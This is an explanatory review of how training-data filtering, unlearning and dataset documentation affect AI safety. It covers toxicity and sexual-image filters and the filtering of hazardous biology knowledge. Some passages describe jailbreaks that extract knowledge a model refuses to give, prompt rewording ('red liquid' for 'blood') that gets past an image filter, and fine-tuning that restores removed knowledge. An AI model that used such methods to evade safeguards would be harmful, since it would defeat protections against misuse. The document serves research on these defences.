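# Making AI safer through its training data: early expectations and how they turned out

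## What did people expect from changing the training data, and how can those expectations be scored?

Training data is the text, images or other material from which an AI model learns. Nearly everything a language model can do comes from this data, including abilities its developers don't want it to have, so the data is an obvious place to work on safety. From about 2018 onwards, researchers and companies expected that filtering out bad material would remove harms without reducing capability, and that scale would make careful selection matter less. They also expected that knowledge removed from a finished model would be gone, and that documenting datasets would change how people built and used them.

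### Where developers can act on the data

Developers build a model in stages, two of which matter most here. The first and largest is pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been trained to respond in any particular way.

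Post-training covers the later stages of training, in which the base model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Developers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Refusal is only a pattern of behaviour, so a model that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen may still contain the explanation, and a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the refusal) may bring it out. Much of the safety interest in training data comes from this problem, since a model that was never trained on the explanation would seem unable to reveal it.

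The earliest way to intervene is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data before pretraining. The crudest filter is a blocklist, which drops every page that contains a listed word. A subtler filter uses a classifier, a program that scores each document. The best-known score is the toxicity score, an automatic estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The developer discards every document that scores above a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a judgment call. Perspective, a widely used scoring service, rates text from 0 to 1, and its documentation recommends thresholds anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). Filters also miss some harmful material and remove some harmless material. A blocklist of slurs, for example, keeps a page of politely worded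 racism but drops a history of racism that quotes slurs. Losing harmless material this way is called over-filtering.

A developer can also gather more data, usually from the open web, and spend less effort on cleaning each item. After training, the developer can use unlearning, which means changing the model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) defines some terms that filtering and unlearning share. The forget domain is the subject that a model should not know, and the retain domain is everything else, where it should still do well. An intervention succeeds to the extent that it lowers performance on the forget domain while preserving it on the retain domain.

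Dataset documentation is a structured account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what people should use it for. It influences people without changing the model itself. The best-known form is the datasheet, a set of written answers to standard questions.

In practice, developers combine these measures with post-training. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information before pretraining, and doing separate safety training afterwards.

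### The four expectations, weak and strong

Each expectation came in a cautious version and a bold one, and people often slid from one to the other without noticing.

The weak expectation for filtering is that removing toxic text from the training data reduces harmful output with a small loss of general ability. The strong expectation is that it eliminates harmful output with no loss. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) makes roughly the weak claim, offering less harmful text for a "marginal decrease" in benchmark performance. Ngo and colleagues wrote that their method "does not solve the problem" but would let researchers "partially mitigate" it. The same two expectations apply to dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make a virus more transmissible. In the weak form, filtering reduces the knowledge the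 model is meant to lose (the forget domain) and mostly spares the knowledge it is meant to keep (the retain domain). In the strong form, filtering removes the forget domain entirely without affecting the retain domain, which is hard to do when the same textbooks cover both.

The expectation about scale developed in work on images. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* that the scale of their dataset, 1.8 billion images with text from the web, "can make up for its noise", meaning text that does not match its image. The weak form of this expectation is that a much larger and noisier dataset can match or beat a small clean one on ordinary tests of accuracy. The strong form is that at sufficient scale the contents hardly matter for either accuracy or harms.

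The step between those two is larger than it looks. Random errors in captions can cancel out because they push the model in different directions, but captions that demean the same group all push it the same way, so adding more of them doesn't cancel the effect. Jia and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They removed pornographic images and called for further analysis of the data, including harmful text, before anyone used such a model in practice. A closely related expectation replaces scale with post-training. If later training can correct behaviour, the reasoning goes, the pretraining data need not be good.

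The founding example of removal is *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to "effectively erase" a language model's ability to recall the Harry Potter books. The weak form of the expectation is that ordinary questions no longer bring out the knowledge, while the rest of the model still works. The strong form is that the knowledge is gone, so neither a clever prompt nor a modest amount of further training will bring it back. The closest published statement to the strong form is in *The WMDP Benchmark*, where Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote that unlearned models, even when jailbroken, "lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user would need.

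Li and colleagues limited that claim to models that a company keeps on its own servers. They stated that their method does not prevent relearning in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Nobody can recall such a model after release, so the important property is durability, or how much further training or effort it takes to bring back a removed capability. Durability matters just as much for knowledge that a filter kept out from the start. Eldan and Russinovich warned that testing a model with prompts could miss knowledge that a more determined attack would find, and they published their model so that others could try such attacks.

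The oldest expectation concerns documentation. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed datasheets for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated as a draft in March 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's sheet answers questions about why the data was collected, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and how it is used, distributed and maintained. In the weak form of the expectation, answering these questions makes a dataset's creators think harder and gives its users the information they need to choose well. The strong form adds that developers across the field will adopt datasheets voluntarily, and that this will change which data they collect, release and train on. Gebru and colleagues also warned that datasheets are not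 "a complete solution" to bias or harm, that creators cannot foresee every use, that writing datasheets takes time, and that teams will probably do it only where it fits their existing routines.

Many of the early authors hedged carefully. Some of the strong forms of these expectations were working assumptions that shaped what people built, but that no paper defended. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), by Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, called the idea that scale averages out bad captions "a widespread belief" in research on image-and-text models, and *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) describes the same attitude as "scale beats noise". Both papers are by critics, who had reason to state the belief in its baldest form. But Longpre and colleagues, who were running experiments on text and had no such dispute, also found that "empirically unsupported intuitions" often guided the design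 of pretraining data. If a strong form turns out to be false, then, the authors who wrote the careful version may still have been right, and the people who were wrong may never have put their belief in writing.

### From a claim to a verdict

Scoring an expectation starts with the claim as its holders worded it, hedges included, and a decision about which version to test. The ideal test compares two models that differ only in their training data. Longpre and colleagues came close to this. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying one feature of the data at a time, and then fine-tuned every model on identical material for each task, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues, who study protein models, also held fixed the number of training steps and the total quantity of data processed. These controls matter because filtering shrinks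 the dataset, and a model that merely trained for less time would look as if the filter had damaged it.

The effect of a filter is unknown unless there is a matching model trained without it. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. When other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on such genomes, they had no unfiltered version to compare it with. As Maiwald and colleagues observe, nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filter, so nobody can say how much of the lost ability the extra training restored.

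Such twins are scarce among leading systems, where they would be most informative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few companies will pay that twice for the sake of a comparison. Researchers therefore train small pairs, which leaves open whether the results carry over to large models. Finished products are a poor substitute, because if a model such as Beam behaves well, an outsider cannot tell from its behaviour alone how much is due to the filter and how much to the safety training.

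Eldan and Russinovich define the ideal result of unlearning. If a model was trained on a dataset *X* and should forget a part of it, *Y*, the target is the model that training on *X* without *Y* would have produced. Researchers use unlearning because retraining is too slow and expensive, so this reference model usually doesn't exist. It would also help show whether unlearning worked. A model that never saw *Y* can still learn it from scratch, so if further training brings the knowledge back, that alone is weak evidence that unlearning failed. The evidence is stronger if the unlearned model learns *Y* much faster than one that never saw *Y*.

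| Expectation | Comparison that would test it | What to measure | What would sink the strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering removes harm without costing capability | The same model trained with and without the filter | Harmful output or forget-domain skill, and retain-domain skill | Harm that remains, or a reliable loss elsewhere |
| Scale makes data choices matter less | Clean and uncleaned data at several sizes of dataset and model | Whether the gap narrows with size, for accuracy and for harms separately | A gap that persists or widens |
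| Removed knowledge is gone | The altered model against one that never saw the material | Answers to plain questions, under attack, and after further training | Cheap recovery |
| Documentation changes practice | Similar teams or periods with and without it | Datasets that people changed, withdrew or declined to use | Datasheets on which nobody acts |

The documentation row is the weakest because teams that volunteer to write datasheets were probably already careful, and no one can observe what would have happened since 2018 without datasheets.

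An expectation, or one of its forms, can receive one of four verdicts. It *held* if good comparisons support it as worded. It *held in part* if they support only the weak form, or support it only under certain conditions. It *failed* if they contradict it. It is *unsettled* if the results conflict or nobody has made the right comparison. A claim that lacks evidence therefore counts as unsettled rather than failed.

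### Hindsight and proxies

Two errors are easy to make when scoring these expectations. The first is hindsight. Jia and colleagues were writing in 2021 about matching pictures to text, but a reader in 2026 can easily take their paper as a promise about chatbots with a billion users. The second is treating every caution as a prediction. A caution in a paper's closing section shows awareness of a risk but doesn't predict the outcome. Revisions also make expectations harder to date. *The WMDP Benchmark* dates from 2024, but a later version opens with the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, so a sentence in that version may have been added after 2024. The 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets* could draw on nearly two years of early use, so its optimism is partly a report of what had already happened.

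The other mistake is to treat a proxy score as a measure of the harm itself. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they call a document "toxic" if it triggers a classifier, whether or not a human reader would agree. This is a bigger problem when the same classifier both filters the training data and scores the finished model, because it will miss the same kinds of harm both times. The problem also arises with images. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, includes a training set with 0% unsafe pictures, but notes that the figure is zero only according to the labelling system that sorted them.

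Measuring a model's dangerous knowledge requires a proxy benchmark, a test made of harmless or less sensitive questions, because publishing a real exam in weapon-making would help the wrong people. Li and colleagues built one with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, chosen because they cover precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous material. They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't take a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. However, a model can score 25%, the result expected from blind guessing among four options, either because it lacks the knowledge or because something stops it from giving answers that it still contains.

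Capability is also measured by proxy. A claim that a change did not reduce capability generally means that scores did not fall on the chosen benchmarks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test performance and what systems do in real use. The number of published datasheets can rise every year without any change in how developers choose their data, so counting them, though tempting, does not show whether documentation has affected those choices.

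## Did filtering out toxic text and sexual images make models less harmful, and at what cost?

The case for filtering toxic text drew on an experiment by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). In *RealToxicityPrompts*, they took 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages and had five language models continue each one 25 times. They scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective and counted the openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or higher. Toxic openings usually led to at least one toxic continuation, but so did 44% to 60% of the harmless openings, depending on the model.

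To test how much training data mattered, Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a little further on web documents with low toxicity scores. Its toxicity figure on harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents instead raised it to 77%, while blocking swear words only lowered it to 43%. Gehman and colleagues called for better selection of pretraining data.

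Ngo and colleagues' other evidence was weaker than it looked. They cited a finding about models "trained solely on Wikipedia", but it came from CTRL, a single model that could write in several styles. CTRL wrote less toxic text when a label at the start of the prompt put it in Wikipedia mode, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also included a real sentence to continue.

None of this came from a model whose developers had filtered its data before pretraining, so it didn't directly test the expectation. Researchers ran those tests between 2021 and 2023, on models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

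### Three ways to filter text

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The creators of C4, a public collection of English web pages used to train many language models, used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". When Longpre and colleagues applied the same list to a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with it, it removed 21% of the data. The choice of words matters a good deal. Ngo and colleagues had to edit their initial list so that it would not remove pages for words like "Asian" and "Canadian".

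The Perspective classifier scores a text by the estimated probability that readers would object to it, so a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 means that an objection is more likely, not that the text is nastier. A developer who sets the filter's threshold at 0.1 therefore discards many documents that are probably fine in order to catch the few that aren't.

Thresholds also don't carry over from one dataset to another. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed 15% of C4 with a threshold of 0.2. Longpre and colleagues removed 39% with a threshold of 0.3, which should be more lenient. This is partly because Welbl's copy of C4, unlike Longpre's, had already been filtered with the blocklist.

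Ngo and colleagues at Cohere wanted a filter that could recognise views rather than particular words. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. Then they wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of the views they wanted to remove, such as a sentence typical of modern white supremacist rhetoric. They took an excerpt from the beginning of each document *d*, appended each trigger phrase *t* in turn, and calculated log *p*(*t* | *d*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the phrase following the excerpt. They kept each document's highest score and discarded documents that scored above −4.0, which made up 3.7% of the data.

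The method removes a document if a language model rates a trigger phrase, such as a racist sentence, as likely to follow it. A racist sentence is much more likely after a racist tirade than after a recipe, but it is also fairly likely after an article about racist tirades, so the filter may remove that article too. The method also needs a large unfiltered model. When Ngo and colleagues tried models with 128 million and 355 million parameters, these could not reliably identify the relevant text. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia. Ngo and colleagues also warned that, because anyone can write a trigger phrase, a government could use the method to remove opposition speech from a dataset.

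### Nine harmless documents for each harmful one

Eleven Cohere employees then read and labelled a sample of documents. Of those the ranking marked for removal, 9.43% were harmful and 83.16% were harmless, or about 8.8 harmless documents for each harmful one. A further 5.86% were expository (a history of racism, for example) or counterspeech, which argues against hateful views. Counting these as losses along with the harmless documents raises the ratio to 9.4.

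The filter was still useful. Only 0.66% of the documents it kept were harmful, and a document it marked was 14 times as likely to be harmful as one it kept. But harmful documents are so rare that most of the marked ones were harmless. Ngo and colleagues seem to have marked the top 10% of documents by score. If so, out of 10,000 documents the filter would mark 1,000, of which 94 are harmful and 832 harmless. The 9,000 it keeps would include another 59 harmful ones, so it would catch 94 out of 153, or about three-fifths. To catch more, it would have to mark documents with lower scores, and an even larger share of those are harmless.

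The threshold used in training removed 3.7% of the data rather than 10%. A higher share of the documents it removed were probably harmful, but it probably also missed more of the harmful documents.

The filter marked nine harmless documents for every harmful one, and the harmless ones weren't a random sample of the web. Losing a random sample would do little harm because there is plenty more web text. But expository text and counterspeech made up 5.86% of the marked documents and 0.80% of the rest, so text that explains or rebuts racism was about seven times as common among the documents the filter removed. The remaining training data therefore contains less racism, but also less text that argues against it.

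### How far toxic output fell

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind ran the best-controlled early test of a classifier filter. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 as published and on three filtered versions, with the same number of training steps for each. They tested the models on Gehman's sentence openings with the same demanding measure, which counts an opening against the model if even one of 25 continuations is toxic.

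| Training data | Documents kept | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output but did not eliminate it. Removing the worst-scoring 15% of documents achieved more than half of the improvement that removing 78% did. The model trained on the remaining 22% still produced something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts and 17% of harmless ones.

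Filtering the model's output was cheaper and did better on these scores. Welbl and colleagues had the model trained on ordinary C4 write up to four continuations, and returned the first one that a separate classifier passed, or the least toxic of the four if none passed. This lowered the figures to 31% for toxic openings, 5% for harmless ones and 1% with no opening, all below those for the strictest data filter. Combining the two methods gave 8%, 1% and 1%. Data filtering still has one advantage, because its effects are built into the model, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the output filter.

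These automatic scores come from the same classifier that did the filtering, so they need checking against human judgement. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings fell roughly in step with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real, though the raters agreed with each other only moderately, as is usual for this kind of work.

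After strong detoxification, though, most of the continuations that the Perspective classifier scored above 0.75 did not seem toxic to human readers. Many were false alarms related to identity. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The 41% in the table therefore probably overstates how much toxicity remained, and a developer who kept tightening the filter to lower that number would have been training the model to avoid the word "gay".

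Longpre and colleagues confirmed the general pattern two years later. On C4, a classifier threshold of 0.95 changed nothing, while thresholds of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 reduced toxic output by 9%, 24%, 35% and 52% relative to the unfiltered model. The blocklist achieved a 26% reduction, about the same as the 0.7 threshold, but discarded 21% of the data rather than 14%. On the Pile, a collection that mixes web pages with books, code and research papers, the strictest threshold reduced toxic output by only 31%, so developers couldn't assume a threshold would work as well on their data as it had in someone else's experiment.

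### What the filters cost in ability

Welbl and colleagues measured ability mainly by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word. The strictest filter raised loss to about the level of an unfiltered model less than a third as large, with 417 million parameters. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, fell sharply, from 50.1% to 34.9%. The 0.2 threshold raised loss on non-toxic documents by only about 1%, which most developers would accept. Human raters saw little difference in grammar, clarity or relevance at any setting.

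Ngo and colleagues also found that unfiltered models did best on standard benchmarks. They had an appealing theory that the filtered models perhaps scored worse because they failed to predict abusive text in the benchmarks themselves. They found hate speech in one of these, the One Billion Word Benchmark, and about 2.3% of its examples contained a word from their blocklist.

They tested this with two small models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text filtered with the blocklist. On the full benchmark, the filtered model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, so lower is better) was 10% higher. The gap was still 10% after they removed the examples containing blocklisted words. On LAMBADA, the filtered model scored almost three percentage points lower with or without those examples. So toxic test questions don't explain the filtered model's worse results, although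 the paper later suggests that they might.

Filtered models may do worse simply because they have less data to learn from. Longpre and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, in which toxicity filters lowered average scores on question-answering tests by 0.7% at a threshold of 0.9 and by 2.7% at 0.3. But their paper also has evidence that this isn't the full explanation, because a different filter removed more data and raised scores.

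This was a quality filter, which rates documents by their resemblance to sources such as Wikipedia and books and drops those that resemble them least. Removing the lowest-rated 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.5%. Removing 54% still raised them by 0.7%, so the effect of a filter evidently depends on what it removes as well as how much.

The quality filters also increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile, but Longpre and colleagues found that they also contained far more profane and sexual material than the other sources, which may be part of the reason. Leaving books out reduced toxic output by 6% and question-answering scores by 2.7%. The content of books can't be the whole reason, though, because toxic output rose by about as much when Longpre and colleagues reversed the filter and removed the *highest*-quality documents.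 They had no explanation for that result.

The result matters because quality filtering was common practice. Longpre and colleagues list 17 well-known language models, from BERT (2018) to LLaMA (2023). All of them used some kind of quality filter on their pretraining data, but only four used a toxicity filter. If the experiment's result holds for these models, the usual way of cleaning web text in those years made them more capable and slightly more toxic.

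Toxicity filters also made models worse at recognising abuse, which matters to people who want to use them to moderate online discussion. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, recognition fell by between 1% and 2% for most thresholds and by 5% for the strictest. The smaller differences deserve some scepticism, since the unfiltered C4 model scored 91.2 on one of the tests in one set of runs and 93.1 in another. But the direction was consistent, and the opposite experiment supports it. Removing the *least* toxic 8% of C4 produced the best recognition of any model, improved question answering by 1.7%, and raised toxic output by 16%. Longpre and colleagues recommended this approach for anyone building a moderation tool. In 2025 another group of researchers deliberately added toxic text and relied on post-training to suppress toxic output.

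### Whose language the filters removed

A filter's average effect can hide larger effects on text about particular groups. Welbl and colleagues compared how much each filter raised the loss on different kinds of text. Before filtering, their model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, it was worse at both, especially the sentences about women. Among the ethnic categories, the original model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering caused the largest decline there. The filter had therefore introduced a new bias rather than strengthened an old one.

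Filtering also widened a gap between dialects. African-American English made up only 0.07% of the documents in C4, and the unfiltered model already predicted tweets in it much worse than tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar effect without filtering pretraining data. They tried four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic after pretraining, including further training on non-toxic comments and steering the model's word choices as it wrote. They tested the model on text that included harmless tweets in African-American English, paired with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English. GPT-2's perplexity (higher is worse) started out about three times higher on the African-American English versions. As they strengthened one of the steering methods, the ratio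 rose to almost 400.

That figure comes from an extreme setting, and some of the damage occurred because the methods were trained on online comments but tested on tweets. Milder results show the same pattern. Another steering method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless white-aligned tweets and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets containing words for minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". When Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare continuations, those from all four methods were more likely to go off topic if the opening was in African-American English.

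Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled examples from which toxicity classifiers learn. Many of the people who label comments don't know African-American English well and mistake ordinary sentences for abuse. A lot of real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat the names themselves as a sign of toxicity. Any filter that relies on such a classifier will make the same errors, whether it filters training data or model output, so the results are relevant to pretraining filters even though Xu and colleagues didn't test one.

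Filtering also helped the people it disadvantaged. Welbl and colleagues had human raters judge the toxicity of their models' replies to tweets in African-American English and white-aligned English. After the strictest filter, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. With 100 samples in each group, the difference between dialects means little, but toxicity clearly fell for both. The filtered model was less abusive to African-American speakers, but it also handled their dialect less well. Welbl and colleagues thought a less biased classifier might avoid this trade-off, and their results don't rule that out.

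### Image generators and the missing women

Companies that built image generators had a stronger reason to filter, because a model that can generate both pornography and images of children can combine the two into sexual images of children. Filtering had the same side effect on their models, and they described it unusually openly.

OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. Its staff trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of each category, then had people label difficult cases until the classifiers improved. They set the thresholds to catch as much as possible, accepting many false alarms, because they reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

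To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and less violent pictures in response to prompts for such content, though OpenAI gave no figures. It was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost only pictures of men, while the unfiltered model produced more men than women.

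OpenAI found the reason in the captions, where filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original dataset probably showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used to filter out sexual images may have been more likely to label a picture of a woman as sexual.

OpenAI compensated by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered set, images of that kind are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as common there, so each one that survived the filter counts four times in training. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier crude because it wanted to restore broad categories, such as pictures of women, and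 a precise classifier would have learned to recognise the banned images themselves. After the reweighting, the change in frequency for both "man" and "woman" was about 1%, and the model's pictures looked much more like those of the unfiltered version.

OpenAI also changed the filter itself for its next model. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes looser general filters for sex and violence, and narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. This change gave the developers more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. Filtering alone didn't make the model safe. An early version could still produce nudity, and testers could ask for "red liquid" when the system would have rejected "blood". OpenAI therefore added checks on prompts and finished images.

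In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator, after removing sexual images from its training data. Fortune (2022) reported that the founder, Emad Mostaque, told users the company could let people generate pornography or images of children, but that allowing both would be disastrous. Some users accused the company of censorship. They also complained that the model no longer imitated particular artists, but Fortune attributed that to a change in how the system processed text, so it shouldn't be counted as an effect of the filtering.

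Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that version 2.0's adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get decent pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company made the filter less aggressive and trained the 2.0 model further on the newly filtered data. According to the company, the new filter still removed adult content, with fewer false alarms. It published no measurement of how much sexual material either version could produce, so its account doesn't show how the change affected safety. The Decoder reported that Emad Mostaque, the company's chief executive at the time, also told critics they could fine-tune the model on sexual images if they wanted to. That option considerably weakens the protection that filtering gives an open-weight model.

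### The verdicts, and what developers do now

The weak expectation, that filtering would reduce harmful output, *held* for text. Two groups compared models that differed only in their training data and found that filtering greatly reduced toxic output, and in one case human readers agreed. For images, the expectation *held in part*, because the best evidence is a company's description of two models, without numbers. The strong expectation, that filtering would eliminate harmful output, *failed* for both text and images.

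The weak expectation about side effects *held in part*. A mild filter reduced general ability by a percentage point or two, and a strict one could reduce it as much as shrinking the model by two-thirds. Even when the average loss was small, it could be larger for women or for speakers of African-American English. Reweighting and narrower filters reversed some of these losses for images. The strong expectation, that filtering would have no side effects, *failed*. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments on C4, the only toxicity threshold that didn't harm question answering also had no effect on toxic output.

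These findings come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, mostly without the post-training that every commercial chatbot now receives. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted toward quality filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the company Reflection, describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. It has a few sentences on filtering sexual content from the pretraining data and doesn't mention a general toxicity filter. It has many pages on quality filtering, which reduced the deduplicated English web text from 47 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to under 7 trillion.

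Reflection also had a different concern about over-filtering. It found that a standard set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the mathematics, code and science text it had selected from the web, so it wrote separate rules for each subject. Other companies may work differently, but Reflection relies largely on post-training to prevent abusive answers, and the trade-off between reducing harm and staying useful now arises there. During one stage of Beam's safety training, refusals of harmful requests improved by 8.3%, while willingness to answer harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage recovered most of the lost willingness but reversed about half of the improvement in refusals.

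According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection still plans to filter its training data, using future filters that look for individual kinds of harm. That is a different task from removing insults, because a document that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous may be polite, well written and useful to a medical student.

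## Can dangerous technical knowledge be filtered out without weakening the rest of the model?

Filtering ought to work better on dangerous technical knowledge than it did on toxic language, which turns up in almost every kind of text. Methods for making a virus more transmissible, for example, appear in a small number of documents, mostly scientific papers, whose specialised words a filter can search for. A model can insult someone without knowing anything in particular, but to help an attacker it needs accurate facts, which it can't pick up from the general tone of the web.

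Dangerous knowledge is hard to filter out because it is closely related to useful science. Toxicity filters did some of their worst damage to text in particular dialects and text about particular groups. Similarly, a filter for dangerous biology would probably most weaken the model's knowledge of the rest of biology, and a test of general ability could easily miss that loss.

For years there was little public evidence on either point. Stella Biderman, of the research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that such experiments are too expensive for most academic and non-profit groups, and that the companies that can afford them are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Of three studies published in August 2025, two found that filtering worked, and the third, from OpenAI, found no clear effect.

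### A two-stage filter for biology

The most detailed of the three is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its forget domain was the biology covered by WMDP, the multiple-choice proxy benchmark that Li and colleagues built. The researchers wanted a filter that could process hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, so they built it in two stages.

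The first stage is a blocklist. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model go through thousands of papers from the forget domain and extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks. This simple text search cleared 91.58% of the documents used in the main part of pretraining.

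The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that reads each remaining document and estimates the probability that it belongs to the forget domain. It learned from 198,184 labelled examples. Most of the original examples were scientific papers, so the classifier could have learned to recognise papers rather than dangerous content. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and ordinary web pages labelled by a larger model. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train one of their models.

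They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more instructive and specialised material. The filtered models repeated a little of their data so that they trained for as long as the unfiltered one. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged. The "weak" filter did the same with the web text, but in the final mixture it replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

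O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the web text. When a classifier checked the documents flagged by the blocklist, and only those it rated more likely than not to be in the forget domain were removed, the figure fell to 0.94%. The classifier's ratings therefore suggest that about eight in nine of the documents removed by the blocklist alone were probably harmless, which is close to the proportion that Ngo and colleagues found when they filtered for racism and other abuse.

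### What the filtered models still knew

O'Brien and colleagues tested biology knowledge in two formats. In the first, the model is given a question with four possible answers and picks one. In the second, called cloze, the researchers pair the question with one answer at a time and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer. After adjusting for length, they count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Guessing scores about 25% in both formats. The general score averages four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

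| Filter on web text | Filter on final mixture | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters brought the cloze score down to roughly chance, but the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance on multiple choice. The gap could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at taking tests. Someone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but a model can still rule out implausible options on the remaining questions. The cloze format is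 probably the better measure because it makes such elimination impossible.

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The averages don't support finer conclusions, because one filtered model beat the unfiltered one by 7 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, and removing biology text is unlikely to have caused that gain.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. They trained the models further on 305 million tokens of papers from the forget domain, for up to 10,000 steps (parameter updates). The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, wore off quickly even when the further training used ordinary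 Wikipedia text. The filtered models learned nothing about the forget domain from that text.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They thought an attacker would find it harder to get suitable training material than computing power, since creating the WMDP questions and datasets had cost more than $200,000.

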